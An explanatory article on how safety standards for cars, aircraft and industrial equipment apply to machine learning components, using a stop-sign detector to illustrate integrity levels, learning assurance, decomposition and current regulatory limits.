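# Assuring machine learning components to the rigour required by safety standards

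## What safety standards ask for and why trained models do not fit them

A functional safety standard sets out how engineers must develop the electronics and software of a machine whose failure could hurt people, and what evidence they must keep. The general standard for industrial equipment is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Carmakers use a specialised version of it, ISO 26262, and aircraft makers use a separate set of documents, including DO-178C for software. The committees wrote these standards for software that people write from explicit requirements. A machine learning (ML) component, meaning a trained model together with the processing of its inputs and outputs, gets its behaviour from data instead. Manufacturers want ML components for tasks that conventional software does badly, such as recognising objects in a camera image. Whoever approves the car,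 aircraft or plant needs evidence as strong as the possible harm warrants, but many of the established methods for producing that evidence do not work for ML components.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI, the British standards body, works through the example of a stop-sign detector in a self-driving car. The first stage cleans up each frame from a video camera and can reject frames too dark or too noisy to use. The next stages draw a box around each object and assign it a type. The result updates a database of tracked objects, which a separate decision component uses to work out what the car should do. One safety requirement is that the detector correctly detect stop signs on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which a sign stands within 80 metres. A missed sign could send the car through a junction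 without stopping, and a false detection could make it brake unnecessarily in front of following traffic.

### Hazards, risk and integrity levels

Safety work begins with the whole vehicle or plant. A hazard is a state or event of the system that could lead to harm. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) gives the example of a car following another too closely. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. ISO 26262 defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk", which allows some risk and requires somebody to judge how much is reasonable. Engineers list the hazards, assess the risk of each and set safety goals to mitigate them. They refine the goals into functional requirements, then technical requirements, and finally requirements on specific pieces of hardware and software.

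Hardware can fail at random, as when a memory cell wears out, and engineers can estimate how often from experience with similar parts. Software fails because of systematic faults, which people introduce during specification, design or development and which are then present in every copy of the product. Such a fault may cause a failure only in a rare combination of circumstances, so counting failures in tests is a weak guide to how many faults remain. The standards therefore regulate how people develop and check the software. Salay and Czarnecki call the underlying idea the safety assurance principle: if developers apply enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failure will be acceptable. Rigour here means how thorough, independent and strong the assurance activities and their evidence are. They add that the principle does not depend on measuring an error rate. For a trained model,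 however, an error rate is usually the first thing people measure.

An integrity level sets how much rigour a function needs, given its risk. Industry uses safety integrity levels (SIL). The car industry uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), from A to D with D the most demanding, and the grade QM for functions that need only ordinary quality management. Aviation uses development assurance levels (DAL), which run in the opposite direction, from A for the most severe consequences down to E. In ISO 26262, engineers first assign the level to a safety goal, and every requirement derived from that goal inherits it.

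The development process is V-shaped. On the left side, engineers turn requirements into an architecture, the architecture into a design for each unit, and the design into code, checking each step against the one before. On the right side, they test the units, then the integrated software, then the whole against its safety requirements. An airbag controller shows how closely these steps can connect. Suppose one safety goal is that the bag must not fire without a crash. A software requirement under that goal might be that two acceleration sensors must both exceed a threshold before the fire command is sent. A programmer writes the comparison. A reviewer can point to the lines that implement the requirement and ask what every other line is for. A tester tries values below, at and above the threshold, and a coverage tool reports any branch the tests never reached.

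Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, sets this out as a catalogue of methods. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83, including eight coding guidelines, ten practices for designing and coding units, eight ways of verifying a unit and three measures of how much code the unit tests cover. The standard recommends or highly recommends each method depending on the ASIL. Some methods prevent faults, others find them so that developers can fix them, and others let the system keep working despite a fault. The results go into a safety case, a documented argument with supporting evidence that traces the finished software back to the hazards.

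Little in that catalogue deals with a component that works as designed but is still not good enough. The stop-sign detector, for example, may miss a sign behind a branch even though nothing has malfunctioned. This kind of limitation is called a functional insufficiency. ISO 21448, a companion standard for cars, covers the resulting hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. The draft that Salay and Czarnecki examined in 2018 dealt with performance limits in the hazard analysis and in vehicle-level testing, but it had no counterpart to the detailed software requirements of ISO 26262.

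### Where a trained model breaks the chain

Trained models first fail to fit the standard at the top of the V, where the specification is written. ISO 26262 relies on engineers being able to specify a component's safety requirements completely and check each refinement against them. Salay and Czarnecki ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. People can give some rules for such a category, but they also need examples, which is a large part of why developers use machine learning for perception. The same holds to a lesser degree for stop signs. A traffic authority can define the sign's shape, colour and lettering, but nobody can write down every pattern of pixels that a real sign produces when it is faded, tilted, wet or half in shadow. Hawkins's 95% requirement sets how often the detector must be right, but not how a programmer could achieve that.

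In practice, training data takes the place of the missing specification, but it is a poor substitute. A specification covers an unlimited set of cases, while a dataset contains a finite number, with no guarantee that they represent the rest. Training cannot replace verification either, because the learning algorithm fits the model to the same examples that would be used to check it. Salay and Czarnecki add that a model may pick up incidental details of its training set, that dangerous cases are often rare and therefore scarce in the data, and that the conditions in which the car drives may drift away from those in which the images were collected.

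Lower down the V, the link between requirement and implementation disappears. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, observe that people cannot read meaning from individual weights, which limits any attempt to trace requirements to them. A reviewer could ask what a line of the airbag code was for, but cannot ask this about a single weight in the stop-sign detector, which may have millions, so code inspection and walkthroughs lose most of their use.

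Structural coverage fails more strikingly. It is informative for ordinary code because different inputs take different paths, so an untested branch means that a test is missing or that the code does something no requirement calls for. In a neural network, every input passes through the same multiplications and additions, so one test case can give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. A single photograph of an empty road would bring the stop-sign detector to full coverage without showing whether it can recognise a stop sign.

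Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure how much of ISO 26262 these obstacles remove. They went through the methods for verification and for testing and judged which would still apply under a given condition. Each method m then counted with a weight R(m, a) of 1 where the standard recommends it at ASIL a and 2 where it highly recommends it. With C(m) equal to 1 for a method that still applies and 0 for one that does not, the score is

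S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a),

which they averaged over the four ASILs. Without a specification, but with an implementation that people can interpret, the score is 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing. With a specification but an implementation that nobody can interpret, verification falls to 0.26, while testing stays at 0.97.

The analysis considers each obstacle separately, but a neural network for perception usually faces both. A method is useful only if neither obstacle rules it out, so by the same scoring at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods would remain. These figures deserve some caution because they rest on two researchers' judgement of what applies, and because they weight methods by how strongly the standard recommends them, not by how many faults each one finds. Salay and Czarnecki also did not consider either obstacle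 absolute. They proposed partial specifications for ML components and noted that some models, such as Bayesian networks, are far easier to interpret than neural networks. Their review is now eight years old and is best read as an early survey of the problem.

The approver of a trained model has no human-written rule for working out what the model will do with an input that nobody has tried. People sometimes blame randomness instead. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, describes AI on its *WG-114* committee page as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". This seems wrong, or at least misleading, for a model that no longer learns once it is in service. Bezzecchi and colleagues hold that such a model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and that it responds consistently to similar inputs.

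Developers train a model offline on powerful computers, using tools and programming languages that may be unsuitable for embedded safety-critical systems, and then transfer it to a much smaller onboard computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the onboard version can differ subtly from the original unless the transfer is strictly controlled.

The people who write the standards largely agree on this. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, set out the gaps in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) also told Asian and Pacific regulators in September that learned behaviour may be difficult to describe fully through the flow-down of requirements on which conventional development relies.

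### Learning assurance and the W-shaped lifecycle

Aviation's approach is to keep the V and attach a second one for the learning. The added work is called learning assurance. EASA defines it, in a definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues reproduce, as planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The component must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise sufficiently (work on inputs outside its training set) and be sufficiently robust (keep working when inputs are noisy or conditions adverse).

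In the joint committee's version of the W, the first V covers developing the model. Developers write requirements for the ML component and its data. They collect, prepare and divide the data, design and train the model, and verify it against the requirements. The second V starts from the trained model, turns it into software or hardware for the aircraft, and integrates it into the system. The existing standards, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware, apply unchanged in this second V. EASA's figure puts system design and verification in an upper V and the data and training work in a lower one, but the activities are much the same.

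For the stop-sign detector, the first V would start with the 95% requirement. The developers would describe the images they need, collect and label them, train the model, and measure its performance on images they had set aside. The second V would start with that fixed model and end with a version running on the car's own computer. Engineers would have to show that the move preserved the measured performance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, this requires checking the integrated system, because examining a single item of software or hardware is not enough.

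The W provides a different kind of traceability from the one that was lost. An auditor can trace a particular version of the model back through its training run to the data, and from there to the requirements on the data. This helps in finding the cause of a fault, but it does not explain why a given weight has the value it has. Assurance therefore depends much more on measured performance. The joint committee acknowledges this in its August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which describe safety in ML as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This differs sharply from a principle under which developers did not need to measure an error rate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the committee's draft still focuses too much on process and too little on the finished model.

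### The new documents and where they stand

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which needs less consensus than a full International Standard. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It also covers some systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. It contains a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a safety lifecycle, a method for deriving requirements, and guidance on data, testing and operation. The older standards still cover hazard analysis.

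ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on principles for building a "project-specific assurance argument" and does not provide a new catalogue of methods to replace the old one. In the introduction, ISO concedes that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements on the process or product characteristics" that would bring the remaining risk of an AI system down to an acceptable level. ISO attributes this to the wide range of applications and the pace at which the technology changes.

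A developer of conventional car software can look up which methods the standard recommends at ASIL D. The developers of the stop-sign detector have no such table, so they must argue that their images, performance measures and thresholds are good enough, and an assessor must decide whether to believe them. Hawkins's use case is an attempt to show such an argument from beginning to end, but even it leaves out some of the specification's requirements.

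Industrial equipment has had a general document for slightly longer, but it is weaker because it sets no requirements. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), is a technical report that describes properties, risks and available methods. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. In its record of the successor project, BSI justifies going further on the grounds that existing cross-industry safety standards do not deal comprehensively with AI, which makes it hard for industries to adopt the technology.

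That successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has three parts. Part 1 is to contain requirements for use alongside the existing functional safety standards, according to the project entry for *Artificial intelligence* from DIN, the German standards institute. Part 2 is to give guidance and Part 3 examples. DIN opened its projects for the first two parts in February 2025. Part 3 is a committee draft, and the latest recorded stage for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* is the close of a vote on 11 April 2026. A draft at that stage normally faces another ballot before publication, so the series is not yet complete.

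In aviation, the central document is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing it, as ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively, in a joint committee formed in 2019. It will turn the W-shaped lifecycle into a list of objectives for ML components, which the committee calls ML constituents. The first issue covers only models up to DAL C that learn offline from labelled examples and do not change in service. It leaves out information security and human factors.

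Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and that August the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE now lists 31 December 2026 as the target and still marks the document as a draft, with a committee meeting due on 7 December. Companion reports with supporting information and worked use cases are planned for June 2027, so the first users may have the objectives for some months before they get examples of how to meet them.

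EASA has published concept papers without waiting for the committee. They set out what it expects of applicants while formal rules are lacking, and EASA has drawn on them to set conditions for early applications. Issue 2, from March 2024, developed learning assurance further and covered AI that assists people (Level 1 in EASA's scheme) or works with them under human oversight (Level 2). In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3 (advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent), reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic). Comments closed on 12 August 2026. The FAA has no comparable body of guidance and works out acceptable evidence with applicants case by case.

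A concept paper is guidance. Binding rules would come through a separate process, which EASA opened on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to EASA's page on the proposal, it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the chapter on high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet published its responses by 10 September. A second proposal is to apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation.

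## Setting the required rigour for a component

While the new documents are still in preparation, developers must decide how much evidence a component needs mostly by following the older standards. Engineers rate the hazard, use the rating to determine an integrity level, and allocate that level to the components whose failure could cause the hazard. For an ML component, they must also judge what the system uses the model for and how well existing methods can deal with that kind of model. These two judgements are recent additions and are much less precisely defined than the other steps.

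The early steps are the same whether or not a component is learned. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box, so engineers can determine the SIL of an AI system as they would for any other. Only the rules for assessing whether the system has reached that SIL may have to differ. They expect autonomous driving to need a SIL, and an assistance system normally to need none if a person can always override it. The second expectation deserves some caution, because a driver who relies on the system may not be watching when it fails. EASA warned regulators in September that people may over-trust a system's outputs and that a human in the loop is not enough alone.

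### Rating a missed stop sign

ISO 26262 breaks risk into severity, exposure and controllability. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists the classes for each factor. Severity runs from S1 (light and moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain), exposure from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C1 (simply controllable) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). Each combination leads to an ASIL or to QM. The combinations for S3 hazards are as follows.

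| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | ASIL A |
| E2 | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B |
| E3 | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C |
| E4 | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |

For every severity, adding the digits of the severity, exposure and controllability classes also gives the rating: a total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM.

In this invented example, the car has no driver at the wheel and works in a city with many stop signs. The hazardous event is that it enters a junction without stopping while other traffic is crossing. A side impact at city speed can kill, so severity is S3. The car meets stop signs on almost every trip, so exposure is E4. Nobody on board can intervene and a crossing driver has very little time to react, so controllability is C3. The result is ASIL D. If the same car worked on a route where it met a stop sign only a few times a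 year, exposure would fall to E2 and the result would be ASIL B, although the camera, the model and the possible injuries would be the same.

The lower rating holds only for that route because it depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to work. An operator who extends the service into the city has to redo the analysis.

Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where a failure of the component would matter. Engineers estimate it by assuming that the detector has missed a sign, so they can't record a low exposure on the grounds that it rarely does. ISO 26262 also doesn't allow them to lower the rating by dividing the situation into narrower ones, such as stop signs at night, in rain, with a lorry crossing, until each one is rare.

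A false detection needs its own rating. If the car brakes hard for a sign that does not exist, the car behind may hit it. This hazard is rated ASIL B, based on S2 for the injuries, E4 for the presence of following traffic and C2 because most drivers keep enough distance to brake. The detector therefore has one requirement at ASIL D and another at ASIL B. In conventional software, engineers could put the two functions in separate modules and show that the less critical one cannot interfere with the other. A single neural network uses the same weights for both, so the whole network has to meet ASIL D.

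Other industries use different scales, some with numerical hazard rates. Aircraft engineers classify failures as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or no effect, corresponding to DAL A to E. In railways, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a SIL 4 function may cause between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ hazards per hour, and a SIL 3 function between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. On the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking (which keeps trains off conflicting routes) is SIL 4 and vehicle door management is SIL 3.

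The same paper compares these rates with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for, and concludes that AI falls short. It probably does, but the rates measure hazards per hour, while accuracy measures the share of inputs a model gets right. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a detector that is right 99% of the time is wrong on about 1,080 of them. Most of those errors cause no hazard, because the next frame corrects them or no junction is near. Comparing the model with the SIL therefore requires working out how an error in a frame becomes a hazard on the road or track.

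### Splitting ASIL D between independent elements

ASIL D is a very demanding target for a perception model, so developers look for ways to bring the component's level down. ISO 26262 provides one, called decomposition. Two redundant elements both implement the requirement, and each may then have a lower level than the original. A requirement at ASIL D can become

- ASIL C for one element and ASIL A for the other,
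- ASIL B for both, or
- ASIL D for one and QM for the other.

Engineers keep the original level in brackets, as in B(D), because some requirements still depend on it. Engineers must integrate the two elements and test the combination to ASIL D, and the targets for random hardware failures do not change.

Each element must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent. Engineers support the claim of independence by analysing dependent failures. They look for cascading failures, where one element's failure causes the other to fail, and for common causes that would make both fail. Running the same software on two computers does not provide sufficient independence, since both copies have the same systematic faults.

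For the stop-sign detector, a split into B(D) and B(D) might pair the camera with a map of known stop signs and a positioning system that locates the car on it. The two could still share a weakness if the developers used the same map to help label their training images. A sign missing from the map would then have gone unlabelled, and the model may have learned to ignore signs like it. Independence is even harder to defend for two neural networks, because both may miss the same faded sign even if different teams trained them. An analysis that looks only for faults could overlook this problem, because neither network would have malfunctioned.

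The split into D(D) and QM(D) leaves the model with no ASIL, but the other element must then meet ASIL D in stopping the car at the right junctions without the model's help. If developers could build that element conventionally, they would have less need of the model. The credibility of any of these splits depends on the architecture, including monitors and redundant channels.

### The use of the model and the kind of model

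An ASIL or SIL doesn't indicate whether anybody knows how to build the component well enough. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI in industrial safety systems, includes an example of a classification scheme intended to help with this. One axis is the way the system uses AI (the usage level), and the other is how far existing standards can deal with the technology (the technology class).

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
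|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-relevant system and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-relevant system without making decisions automatically, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps only to develop the system, where the resulting function can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Helps only to develop the system, where the resulting function cannot |
| C | Stands outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
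| D | Stands outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of separation and control of its behaviour |

The stop-sign detector would be at A1, since the car acts on its output without human confirmation. Components at the same level can differ greatly in how much they matter to safety. At A2, for example, a diagnostic model may be critical to keeping the system safe or may be one minor contributor among many, and ISO/IEC note that the evaluation can change accordingly. Level B concerns tools. ELISA (2026), a group that works on the use of Linux in safety applications, notes that the draft successor to the report has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

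Class I is for technology that developers can build and review entirely with existing functional safety standards. Class II is for technology for which those standards are not sufficient, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk enough. Class III is for technology for which developers cannot identify such requirements and methods. One component may contain elements from different classes. The C++ libraries that carry out a neural network's arithmetic belong in Class I, because reviewers can examine them like other code, while the deep learning model is more likely to be Class II or III. A simple linear function whose parameters an engineer has set by hand can be Class I throughout, because another engineer can check the knowledge behind them.

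The technology class and usage level together determine how a component can be assured. Class I technology can follow existing concepts at every usage level. Class II technology at levels A1 to C needs what ISO/IEC call an "appropriate set of requirements". For Class III at those levels, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate methods when they published their report in 2024. At level D the class does not matter, because conventional measures protect the safety function from whatever the model does. Level D is also the only level at which the model may keep learning in service.

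To find the appropriate requirements for a Class II model, developers work through three stages: acquiring the data, inducing knowledge from it (which includes training) and producing outputs. At each stage they name the properties they want, relate these to topics and then to detailed methods, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods. For the detector, one desirable property might be that the data represents the roads where the car will drive. A method might be to compare the images with a survey of those roads, and a criterion might be a minimum number of images for each kind of lighting. Developers must then show, in an overall argument, that the criteria agree with an ordinary principle for accepting risk, such as keeping it as low as reasonably practicable.

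The border between Class II and Class III is the weak point. A model is in Class II if somebody can find methods that reduce its risk sufficiently, but the developer needs to know whether such methods exist. The classification therefore records the outcome of the assurance work more than it guides that work. ISO/IEC's table also omits the integrity level, so a detector at SIL 1 and another at SIL 3 receive the same entry if both are at usage level A1 and in Class II. ISO/IEC accept that the effectiveness of the extra methods varies with the application and the usage level, but leave the developer to determine by how much.

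The scheme gives developers a strong incentive to keep AI out of the safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes such a design. The AI predicts how hydrogen will spread to help operators understand the situation. A separate emergency shutdown system, built on a conventional safety logic solver, performs the safety function. The developers therefore placed the AI at level D.

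That seems sensible as a design, but level D is questionable. An operator who sees a reassuring forecast may wait longer before acting, leaving more leaks for the shutdown system to handle. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system. At level C the class of the model matters again, and a Class III model would have no accepted route. Engineers who claim level D should therefore consider how people will use the output as well as whether the electronics are separate.

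### How aviation scales its objectives

EASA also uses two scales, but they measure different things from those in TR 5469. One is the AI level, which describes how a person and the system share authority. Level 0 covers AI that gathers and analyses information but has no direct contact with the user and no link to decisions. The scale then runs from assistance at Level 1 to advanced automation at Level 3, and from Level 2 upwards the system can decide and act automatically.

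Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper splits each of the upper three levels in two. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the paper's opening chapters, explains the divisions. At Level 1A the system improves what a person perceives, and at 1B it helps the person choose. At 2A it helps the user reach the user's own goal, and at 2B the user and the system share a goal. At 3A a person can intervene remotely when alerted, and at 3B nobody is involved.

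The other scale is the assurance level, which is the DAL for aircraft and their operation and a software assurance level for air traffic management. A low AI level does not imply a low assurance level. For example, a display that helps a pilot find the runway leaves every decision to the pilot, but showing the wrong position just before touchdown could be much more dangerous than an automatic system setting the wrong cabin temperature.

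DO-178C, which covers conventional aviation software, scales its objectives by assurance level, with 71 at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. The higher levels also require someone other than the developer to verify more of the results. EASA applies the same principle in Issue 02 of the concept paper, which has a chapter on proportionality that adjusts the objectives for risk and, separately, for information security. Under Proposed Issue 03, applicants must always complete the full opening analysis, including the safety, security and ethics assessments. The depth of the rest (AI assurance, human-centred design and the mitigation of remaining risks) varies with the AI level and the criticality of the application.

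Even when a lower level has fewer objectives, practitioners still have to choose techniques to meet them. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a UK-based professional network, tries to guide part of this choice in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B). The document sets objectives for the computation, the architecture around it and the whole platform, and gives examples of ways to satisfy each. The 2022 version added a discussion of how the choice of techniques should depend on criticality, to help practitioners draw up their own scheme. It also contains an illustrative scheme with two levels of criticality.

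That scheme covers only the computation. For the stop-sign detector, this means the data, the task, the learning algorithm, the software and the processor, but not a monitor running alongside the model or the behaviour of the car. The scheme also has only two levels, compared with four ASILs, so a team at ASIL B or C would have to argue which level applies. The club treats the objectives as provisional. It considers their theoretical justification much stronger than their practical one, and does not yet judge them "proven through use". SCSC-153B is therefore a useful starting point for a project plan, but an assessor does not have to accept its choices.

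### The present ceilings

In aviation, the procedure can currently assign a level that no ML component can meet. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only applications whose ML components contain no items at IDAL A or B (an IDAL is the assurance level of an individual piece of software or hardware). This is because operational experience with ML is limited and accepted assurance techniques are lacking. The first issue of ED-324 stops at IDAL C because its committee, which includes regulators, works by consensus and has not agreed on even initial guidance for A or B.

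The FAA has not published an equivalent limit, but its roadmap calls for starting with narrow, low-criticality functions and expanding as confidence grows. Its pathfinder project, a Collins Aerospace system that advises on cruising altitude, is at DAL D.

Applicants cannot avoid the ceiling by arguing that the model is only a small part of a larger system, because both EASA and the FAA require the full rigour of the level assigned to the ML component. System designers still seem free to assign a lower level in the first place by giving the dangerous part of the function to an independent conventional element.

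Proposed Issue 03 may loosen this a little. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, it includes the idea of a net safety benefit, under which an AI system's required assurance level could be reduced by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions and could not take a system below a fixed minimum level.

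Neither EASA's June announcement of the draft nor its September paper for regulators mentions lifting the limit at IDAL A and B, so applicants would be wise to assume it will stay. In that case, the net safety benefit could matter most at level B, where lowering the level by one step would make approval possible. Whether that is compatible with EASA's September statement that AI "cannot lower safety expectations" depends on how strictly the board interprets the benefit. A system that prevents more accidents than it causes may still cause the kind of accident that the original level was meant to prevent.

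Industrial equipment faces an older barrier. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) points to a row in Part 3 of IEC 61508 that lists AI as "not recommended" at SIL 2 or above, because it may harm properties such as predictability, simplicity and ease of verification. In the 2010 edition, the row appears among software architecture techniques and covers AI used for fault correction, a narrower use than a learned safety function. A developer may still use a technique that is "not recommended" after justifying it and agreeing the justification with the assessor. In practice, many people read the row as a general warning against AI, and several standards derived from IEC 61508 are just as strict.

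Little seems to have changed since, as the successor to TR 5469 is still unfinished. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* reports that nobody currently uses AI at the higher SILs on the railways.

Cars have no formal limit on the integrity level at which AI may be used. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* describes ISO 26262 as the only safety standard known to its authors that allows AI, and only because the standard does not mention AI. A developer may propose a neural network at ASIL D, but then has to persuade an assessor using the standard's methods, most of which Salay and Czarnecki found do not fit neural networks.

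### Whether an integrity level means anything for a model

Integrity levels are useful if components developed to a higher level are safer. For conventional software, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes increasingly rigorous techniques as the established solution, but the belief that they work rests largely on long experience and expert agreement. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the methods a team used. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) points out that aviation's assurance guidelines intentionally avoid failure probabilities for software.

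Still, the methods have a plausible connection with the faults. For example, ISO 26262 lists a strict form of test coverage in which the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the result by itself. The standard recommends it at ASIL A to C and highly recommends it at ASIL D. If the programmer of the airbag controller had written "or" where the requirement says "and", such tests would very probably have exposed the mistake.

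It is much harder to say what a team training a stop-sign detector should do at ASIL D that it need not do at ASIL B. It could collect twice as many images, have a second person check every label, or train several models and combine their answers. No established result links any of these measures to a given reduction in dangerous failures, though each sounds more rigorous, let alone a result that also holds for detecting pedestrians. Some measures even work against each other. For example, training a model to withstand small disturbances in an image often makes it less accurate on ordinary images.

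One difficulty is that many of a model's failures are functional insufficiencies, which can occur even when nobody has made a mistake that a more careful process would have caught.

The level assigned to an ML component still indicates how much care was taken in building and checking it, though it is a poor guide to how well the model performs. ML components have many ordinary systematic faults, such as a batch of mislabelled images, a colour channel in the wrong order, or verification images that leaked into the training set. Independent review and careful configuration control can find these faults, and it is reasonable to require more of both when a failure would be more serious. The code and hardware that run the model can follow the existing standards at the assigned level.

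One response is to give the model a quantitative safety objective as well as a DAL. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* anticipates that aircraft developers will do this, though until now they have given such objectives only to hardware. It relates the model's performance measures to the system's objectives, using an aircraft emergency braking system as its example. This has a clear advantage over a DAL alone, because a model that falls short of its requirements can lead to failures of the whole function, and the numbers measure how much it contributes to them.

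Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone is insufficient when the required confidence is very high, and that engineers must also thoroughly understand the system's internal design and operation. Engineers largely lack that understanding of neural networks, so at the highest levels they have neither proven methods nor enough evidence from tests. At lower levels, tests can provide much more of the required evidence. The aviation ceiling therefore looks reasonable, although its position between B and C rests on consensus rather than a derivation.

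### Adjusting the level for the difficulty of the task

Diemert, Millet, Groves and Joyce (2023), in *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed keeping safety integrity levels (SILs) but adjusting them for the complexity of the task. They assess complexity by the entropy of the inputs (roughly, how varied and unpredictable they are) and the non-determinism of the outputs. They combine this assessment with the SIL already allocated to the component to get an AI-SIL, which developers use to select methods for building and verifying the component.

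For example, an ML component that estimates a motor's temperature from four sensor readings could have the same SIL as the stop-sign detector. Under a conventional SIL, both would need the same rigour. The detector receives millions of pixel values from an open road, so its AI-SIL would be higher and its developers would have to do more. This matches the common-sense view that a harder task allows more failures to go undetected. It also fills a gap in TR 5469, whose classification does not take the SIL into account.

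Braband and Schäbe had earlier argued instead that the SIL of an AI system comes from the hazard analysis alone and that any special treatment belongs in the assessment rules. The disagreement is partly about labelling, since an AI-SIL is in effect a way of choosing those rules. But danger and complexity are worth keeping separate, because a dangerous but simple task and a less dangerous but complex one could get the same AI-SIL and still need different remedies. The first might need a redundant channel, and the second might need better data or a narrower ODD.

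Entropy is also a doubtful measure of how difficult perception is. Most of the variety in road images comes from clouds, foliage, buildings and other cars, much of which a detector can safely ignore. A sticker across a stop sign adds almost nothing to the entropy of the images but may still cause the detector to miss the sign.

A more basic objection is that the correction does not clarify how the methods affect failures. A higher AI-SIL gives the developer a longer list of methods, but the benefit of that list is as uncertain as before. Comparative evidence would help more than a finer scale. Several teams could develop detectors for the same task, some using a light set of methods and others a demanding one. An independent party could then count each detector's dangerous misses on the same verification data, which the developers had never seen. If the demanding set did not produce fewer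 misses, there would be little reason to require it.

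## Finding where a component needs most assurance effort

An integrity level sets how much assurance a component needs, but not where the team should focus its effort. The team can rarely spread that effort evenly. For the stop-sign detector, Hawkins lists six features of the surroundings that vary: four grades each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. They make 1,728 combinations, or about 74,000 when paired with the 43 types of sign in the data, which is more than the roughly 52,000 images in the whole dataset. The team can start choosing where to focus by separating the parts that need ML-specific treatment from those that do not.

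### Ordinary rules and ML-specific rules

Much of an ML component is ordinary software. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes what each of the two car standards covers. ISO 26262 covers the vehicle function as a whole and every element without AI, including conventional processing steps inside an AI system. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a unit and its trained models.

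In the stop-sign detector, the code that resizes frames and rejects dark ones therefore stays under ISO 26262, while the network that finds and classifies signs comes under ISO/PAS 8800. But if the pre-processing code changes a frame's brightness in a way that is absent from the training images, the code may pass its own tests while the network starts to miss signs.

Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE applied the division to a neural network that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. An estimate that is too low could lead the car to overcharge the battery, which may overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. The network estimates the charge from voltage, current and temperature. A conventional monitor reads voltage and temperature and can block the estimate when it falls outside a safe range. The monitor is simple enough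 for developers to build to a high integrity level under ordinary rules.

To find out what remained for the ML-specific rules, they took the measures that ISO 26262 lists against sensor failures and assigned each to the monitor or the network. Three concerns stayed with the network:

- Checks during operation must notice when its output sticks at a plausible value or oscillates.
- Test patterns with known answers must reveal a stuck or offset output.
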